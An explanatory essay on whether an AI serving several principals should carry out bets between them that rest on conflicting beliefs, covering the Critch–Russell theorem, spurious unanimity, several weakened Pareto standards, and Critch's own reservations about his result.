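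The Kelly criterion is a strange way for people to bet influence. It suits someone who values each doubling of their stake equally, but influence usually matters only at certain tipping points, such as the 2 to 1 odds at which Alice gets a whole cake. A selfish member would ignore bets that couldn't move the weights past a tipping point and care a great deal about those that could. Alice was betting selfishly in this way when she claimed to be 50/50 about the colour.

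The post concludes that the bets make sense for the coalition but not necessarily for each member, and it calls them altruistic. Each member accepts them because they keep the joint policy Pareto-optimal, even when a different bet would be better for that member. Goodwill matters more in such a coalition than among the owners of a robot, because if the cake turns out to be red, Bob has to hand it over himself.

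## Is unanimous approval worth respecting when it rests on conflicting beliefs?

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet on the cake to an even split, because each expects 27 from it instead of 20. Both also know that one of them will get 30 and the other nothing, whatever the colour. Critch and Russell proved that a robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. Their proof doesn't show that the robot should carry it out, and several economists argue that agreement based on conflicting beliefs is no reason to think a policy is better.

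### Agreement for incompatible reasons

When people want the same thing for different reasons, the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called their agreement *spurious unanimity*. If they disagree about both facts and values, the two disagreements can cancel out. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997, argues that the Pareto principle is too broad because it treats such agreements like any others. He imagines an observer, such as a policymaker, who has to compare two options when everybody prefers the same one. His argument has three premises:

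- The observer needs a reason to rank the option everybody prefers above the other.
- People's preferences are not in themselves such a reason.
- The observer's reasons may come only from people's preferences and from their reasons for those preferences.

The second premise matters most. Mongin points out that a smoker may prefer to go on smoking even if stopping would be better for them, and that a taste for reading doesn't entitle anybody to better-funded libraries. Everybody in a town may want a new bridge without having thought about how it will redirect trade. Under the third premise, the observer can't bring in outside values. The observer therefore has to look at people's reasons, and Mongin concludes that an agreement has no normative force if those reasons conflict. He doesn't assume that anybody is irrational, since Alice and Bob can both have coherent beliefs.

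*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the best-known example, a version of which appeared earlier in Dietrich's comparison of pooling methods. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel, and either can still back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so his expected utility from fighting is at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, and he wants to fight. Each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, so they could never both want the duel if they had the same beliefs.

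Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

Differences in taste also lead people to make deals, and few economists object to those. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler compare the bet on the price of oil with a swap of fruit. Two people have an apple and a banana each. One likes apples twice as much as bananas, and the other the reverse, so they trade until the first has both apples and the second has both bananas. The arithmetic is the same as for the oil bet, with 2/3 and 1/3 measuring tastes instead of probabilities. But neither fruit trader is mistaken, whereas a high oil price can't have a probability of both 2/3 and 1/3.

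Mongin's objection is broader, since he argues that spurious unanimity can arise even when people know exactly what will happen. The narrower objection is enough to count against the cake bet. Brandl gives an example with the same 90% and 10% beliefs, in which a policy looks good to two people only because they expect different things. If they agreed on any probability between 20% and 90% for the first possibility, both would prefer the alternative. Alice and Bob would likewise both prefer the split if they agreed on any probability of red between 1/3 and 2/3.

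The comparison with fruit assumes that we can distinguish people's beliefs from their tastes, but Alice's choices alone can't show whether she expects a red cake or just cares more about red cake. According to Pivato and Tchouante, the economists Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont reject attempts to weaken the Pareto condition partly because of difficulties like this. Critch and Russell avoid the problem by assuming that each principal's prior and utility function are separately known.

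### When people agree on the probabilities

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose a weaker condition, which they call *restricted Pareto*. It applies only to policies for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such policies, society must be too.

They prove that this condition holds if and only if society adds up people's utilities with fixed weights and takes a weighted average of their beliefs. The weights on beliefs may differ from the weights on utilities, and some may be negative unless society meets further conditions.

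A condition about agreed probabilities also determines what society does when people disagree. The proof starts with an event to which everybody gives a 50% chance. Everyone is indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting the same prize if it doesn't, so society must be indifferent too, and must also give the event a 50% chance. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler assume that any event can be divided into less likely ones, which lets them extend this argument to every event and show that society's probability is a weighted average of everyone's.

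None of the economists whose standards appear in this section discuss the cake, so the calculations that apply their standards to it are not theirs. Restricted Pareto doesn't apply to the choice between the bet and the split, because Alice thinks the bet has a 90% chance of getting her the whole cake and Bob thinks that chance is 10%. Society can therefore reject the bet even though both of them want it. If society averages their beliefs equally, it gives red a 50% chance. The bet then scores 15 and the split 20, whatever weights society puts on their utilities.

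Agreement about probabilities can also be misleading. Suppose the cake is in a red, blue or green box, and Alice and Bob originally thought all three equally likely. Alice has secretly looked in the red box and Bob in the blue one, and both boxes were empty. Each now gives the green box a 50% chance. The robot can open either the green box or both of the others, and it will split any cake it finds. Alice and Bob are indifferent and agree on each option's chance of finding the cake, so restricted Pareto requires society to be indifferent too. But the cake must be in the green box, as they would both realise if they talked.

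*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), the published version of Pivato and Tchouante's paper, objects that restricted Pareto can force society to follow preferences that everybody would abandon after pooling their private information. Mongin and Pivato call this problem *complementary ignorance*, because each person lacks what the other knows. A planner could notice it from people's beliefs alone, since Alice gives the red box no chance and Bob gives the blue box none. Averaging their beliefs equally still gives each of those boxes a 25% chance. Geometric pooling gets the right answer here because it rules out any box that either person has ruled out.

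Complementary ignorance is less of a worry when the principals have already told each other everything they know, as Critch and Russell assume, but it matters a great deal when they haven't.

### A single belief under which everyone gains

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler think it is fine for people with different beliefs to make a deal, as long as the deal doesn't depend on the difference. Under their *no-betting Pareto* standard, replacing one policy with another is an improvement if it meets two conditions:

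- Everyone affected by the change prefers the new policy, judging by their own beliefs.
- There is some single belief that would lead all of them to prefer the new policy if they all held it.

Nobody has to hold the belief in the second condition. In their example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She gives it a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he offers to put up the $1 million in return for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million. Both would want the deal if they shared any belief that put the chance of success above 1/6, so it is an improvement by this standard.

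The cake bet is not an improvement on the split, because no shared belief would make both Alice and Bob prefer it. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that the same is true whenever people who dislike risk trade guaranteed amounts of money for a bet with one another. Each would take the risk only if they expected to have more money on average. Under a shared belief they can't all expect more, because a bet only moves money between them.

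An outsider can also take advantage of people who make such bets. Suppose the robot can cut the cake anywhere, and a bookmaker learns that Alice and Bob both prefer the original bet to an even split, so Alice must think red is more than 2/3 likely and Bob must think the same of green. If they start with an even split, the bookmaker can offer Alice 10 crumbs if the cake is red in return for 12 of hers if it is green, and offer Bob the reverse. Both accept, and the bookmaker keeps 2 crumbs whatever the colour.

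Another of their theorems connects this standard to fixed weights. A shared belief that makes everyone prefer the new policy exists if and only if, for every fixed weighting of the people affected, the new policy has a higher weighted sum of utilities than the old one in at least one state of the world. With equal weights, the split has a higher sum than the bet whichever colour the cake is, so no such belief exists.

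A robot with fixed positive weights always passes the no-betting test in problems like the cake, where it sees everything that matters before it acts. It picks the action with the highest weighted sum in every state, so no other policy can have a higher sum in any state, and none can count as an improvement. Critch and Russell's objection to fixed weights therefore depends on the stronger, ex ante standard.

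The no-betting standard doesn't require Alice and Bob to give up the bet if they have already agreed to it, because each believes they would be worse off without it. By this standard, neither the bet nor the split improves on the other, so the robot may keep whichever policy it starts with.

The standard also depends on which possibilities we include. Suppose Alice and Bob are certain that the cake won't be blue, and somebody adds a clause to the bet that gives each of them a prize worth 100 if it is. Given their beliefs, the clause doesn't change what the bet is worth to either of them. But if both gave blue a 10% chance and red and green 45% each, the bet would be worth 23.5 to each of them, while a split would be worth 20 whatever the color. The bet now counts as an improvement because of a possibility that both consider impossible.

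Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler acknowledge this problem. They could avoid it by considering only beliefs that lie between those of the people involved, but they are reluctant to, because if two people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and then both may be wrong, even about something they agree on.

### Every belief in between

The economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong consider only weighted averages of people's beliefs, according to Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's description of a 2012 draft. For Alice and Bob, this means every probability of red from 10% to 90%. A policy is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, for each of these beliefs, there is another policy that would be better for at least one person and no worse for the rest if everybody held that belief. A policy is *belief-neutral efficient* if there is no such alternative under any of these beliefs. Some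 policies are neither, because there is such an alternative under some of these beliefs but not others.

The bet is inefficient by this test. In each pair of expected utilities below, Alice's comes first:

| Shared probability of red | The bet | A better policy | What the better policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27, 3 | 27, 6 | Gives Alice everything with 70% probability, otherwise splits |
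| 70% | 21, 9 | 21, 18 | Gives Alice everything with 10% probability, otherwise splits |
| 50% | 15, 15 | 20, 20 | Splits |
| 10% | 3, 27 | 6, 27 | Gives Bob everything with 70% probability, otherwise splits |

None of these alternatives depends on the colour. If Alice and Bob both thought red 90% likely, the bet would leave Bob with a small chance of a whole cake. He would rather have a larger chance of half a cake, and the robot could give him that without making Alice worse off. The same is true of any shared probability of red strictly between 0% and 100%.

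The even split is efficient because no policy can give Alice and Bob more than 40 in total under a shared belief. Unlike the no-betting standard, this test therefore favours the split even if the robot has already been told to carry out the bet.

The objection is that which policy is better depends on the belief used to judge it. Someone who thinks red is 90% likely would replace the bet with a policy that usually gives Alice the whole cake, and someone who thinks it 10% likely would usually give the cake to Bob. No single policy beats the bet for every belief from 10% to 90%. Any replacement is worse for Alice or Bob, judged by that person's own beliefs, and the even split is worse for both.

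### People who reserve judgement

People often have no single probability in mind. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study people who consider a range of probabilities and call one policy at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every probability in the range. Otherwise they may reserve judgement. The ordinary Pareto condition doesn't account for reserved judgement, so Kurata and Nakamura examine a counterpart under which society shouldn't consider one policy at least as good as another if nobody does.

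In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to each. Depending on world events, the reform will be worth 30 to one of them and −70 to the other. Both put the chance that events favour the first politician between 20% and 80%. The first politician expects 10 from the reform if that chance is 80%, and the second expects 10 if it is 20%. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good, so under the new condition society can't say so either. But their utilities from the reform always add to −40, so a planner who weights them equally must prefer the status quo.

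The politicians consider the same range of probabilities, but their agreement is spurious because each relies on a different part of that range. Alice and Bob would be in the same position if each thought the probability of red could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Neither could then say that the split was at least as good as the bet.

Kurata and Nakamura prove that if people's tastes are diverse enough, this condition forces society either to give weight only to people who share one precise belief or to follow a single person's tastes. They therefore limit the condition to choices on which people's tastes don't conflict. Society must then consider a range of beliefs too. For every way of picking one belief from each person's range, society's range must include some weighted average of the beliefs picked.

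Suppose, for example, the reform is worth 30 to both politicians in the good case and −70 to both in the bad case, so it is worthwhile only if the good case has at least a 70% chance. One politician puts that chance between 60% and 80%, and the other between 20% and 30%. Neither will say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. If society could adopt 80%, it would approve the reform anyway.

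In a companion paper from January 2026, Kurata and Nakamura apply the same condition to people who agree on the probabilities but aren't sure of their own tastes. Society can respect everybody's tastes, provided everyone ranks some pair of outcomes the same way without hesitation. For each combination of utility functions that people consider, society's own set of utility functions must include a weighted sum of them. The contrast suggests that reserving judgement causes serious trouble only when people can rely on different probabilities.

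### The case for letting them bet

Alice and Bob can reply that the cake and the robot belong to them. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from the democratic principle that people are entitled to what they jointly decide. Voters may unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them don't prefer, perhaps for tactical reasons, and the result is still legitimate. He thinks spurious agreement probably creates a problem for the democratic principle, but not one serious enough to call it into question. His argument concerns an observer judging which option is better. Even if the observer has no reason to approve of Alice and Bob's decision, he may have no right to interfere with it. One can therefore accept Mongin's argument and still think the robot should carry out the bet.

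The principals can also ask whose judgement should replace theirs. Averaging their beliefs gives red a 50% chance, which neither of them believes, and whoever proposes averaging may know less about the cake than they do.

However, an observer can see a problem with the bet without having an opinion about the colour. Compared with the split, the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 20. Someone with an equal chance of being Alice or Bob would expect 15 from the bet and 20 from the split, whatever the colour. This argument requires comparing Alice's utility with Bob's and depends on their dislike of risk. In the $100 bet about Michael Jackson's birth year, the winner gains exactly as much as the loser loses.

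Consent is weaker when principals act for other people. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler don't think people's beliefs deserve the same deference as their tastes. They can imagine someone arguing otherwise, but not in the case of a pension fund, which bets with its members' savings. They suggest regulators could ask the parties to a large financial deal to name one belief under which none of them would lose. Critch and Russell's principals may be companies or states, so the people who bear the losses may never have agreed to the bet.

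Critch's argument for ex ante Pareto optimality is that it makes cooperation more likely. He told Filan that if a plan could be better for one side without being worse for the other, the talks may fail needlessly, because that side may prefer its outside option. A mediator who doesn't know the outside options can improve the odds of a deal by offering each side as much as possible.

Suppose each person's outside option is equally likely to be worth anything from 10 to 30, independently of the other's. There is a 25% chance that Alice and Bob will both accept the split, which is worth 20 to each, and a 72% chance that they will both accept the bet, which each values at 27.

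If each outside option is worth exactly 22, both principals will accept the bet but not the split. No policy that ignores the colour can satisfy both, because it can give them at most 40 in total and they need at least 44. Whether they should want the deal depends on where the 22 comes from. If each could get a different cake worth 22 for certain, taking the bet means giving up a total of 44 for a total of 30.

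Now suppose that without a deal they will fight over the cake. Each is 90% sure of winning, and the fight will cost each of them 5, so each expects 0.9 × 30 − 5 = 22. They can't both be right, and the fight will actually leave them with a total of 20. They still refuse the split, since it offers each less than they expect from fighting. They accept the bet, which leaves them with a total of 30.

In this case the bet even counts as an improvement under the no-betting standard. If both thought the colours equally likely and the fight evenly matched, each would expect 15 from the bet and only 10 from the fight. Critch's argument is therefore strongest when the alternative to a deal is a gamble on conflicting beliefs. He is particularly worried about such cases, and told Filan that if countries or companies can't agree to share powerful AI systems, they may fight wars over them or waste effort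 in battles over technical standards.

### Critch does not recommend his theorem

Despite this argument, Critch told Filan that he doesn't regard his theorem as a recommendation. He called it "simultaneously a negative result" because he thinks the process it describes can lead to many bad outcomes. A principal can lose only a limited amount on a single bet, but an AI system that settles a bet at every step can keep taking influence from a principal with inaccurate beliefs for as long as it runs.

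Critch illustrated the danger with the podcast itself. Suppose the recording software spies on its users, and Filan knows this but Critch doesn't. Critch agrees to the interview because he expects his privacy to be safe, and he loses a bet he didn't know he was making. His theorem doesn't cover this case, because Filan has withheld information, but the example shows what could happen if people used the formula without first sharing what they know.

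Filan replied that people already accept institutions that reward knowledge, such as the stock market, and that these institutions are fairly stable. Critch pointed to the Occupy Wall Street protests. He thinks the stock market does some good and gives people a reason to predict well, but also concentrates wealth among people who already have the resources to predict well. Filan observed that someone who knows nothing about individual companies can still buy an index fund, which holds a share of the whole market, and Critch answered that nobody becomes a billionaire that way.

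A principal can do something similar under Critch and Russell's formula. Suppose Carol joins Alice and Bob with an equal starting weight, and for every coin toss she adopts the average of Alice's and Bob's forecasts, weighted by their current weights. If Alice gives heads a 60% chance and Bob gives it 40%, Carol starts at 50%. After a head, Alice's weight rises from 1/3 to 0.40 and Bob's falls to 0.27, but Carol's stays at 1/3, and her next forecast is 52%. Her weight never changes, however the coin lands, because her forecast always matches the group's weighted average. This protects only people willing to rely on others' forecasts, whereas Critch is concerned with people who trust their own and are wrong.

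Filan also asked how the work might make the world worse. Critch said someone might simply run the formula. Everyone involved would happily sign up because the plan would look excellent by their own beliefs, and then those with mistaken beliefs would get "really screwed over". He thought this unlikely. More broadly, he hopes the world won't permanently adopt an arrangement that leaves huge numbers of people, or whole systems of values, with no say in what AI does.

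Critch sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. He thinks Harsanyi's fixed weights give up some cooperation and also need an added requirement of fairness, but he doesn't yet know the right combination. One possibility is to guarantee the loser a minimum share of less than half, as the robot did when either principal could walk out. Alice and Bob would then make a smaller bet that both still prefer to an even split.
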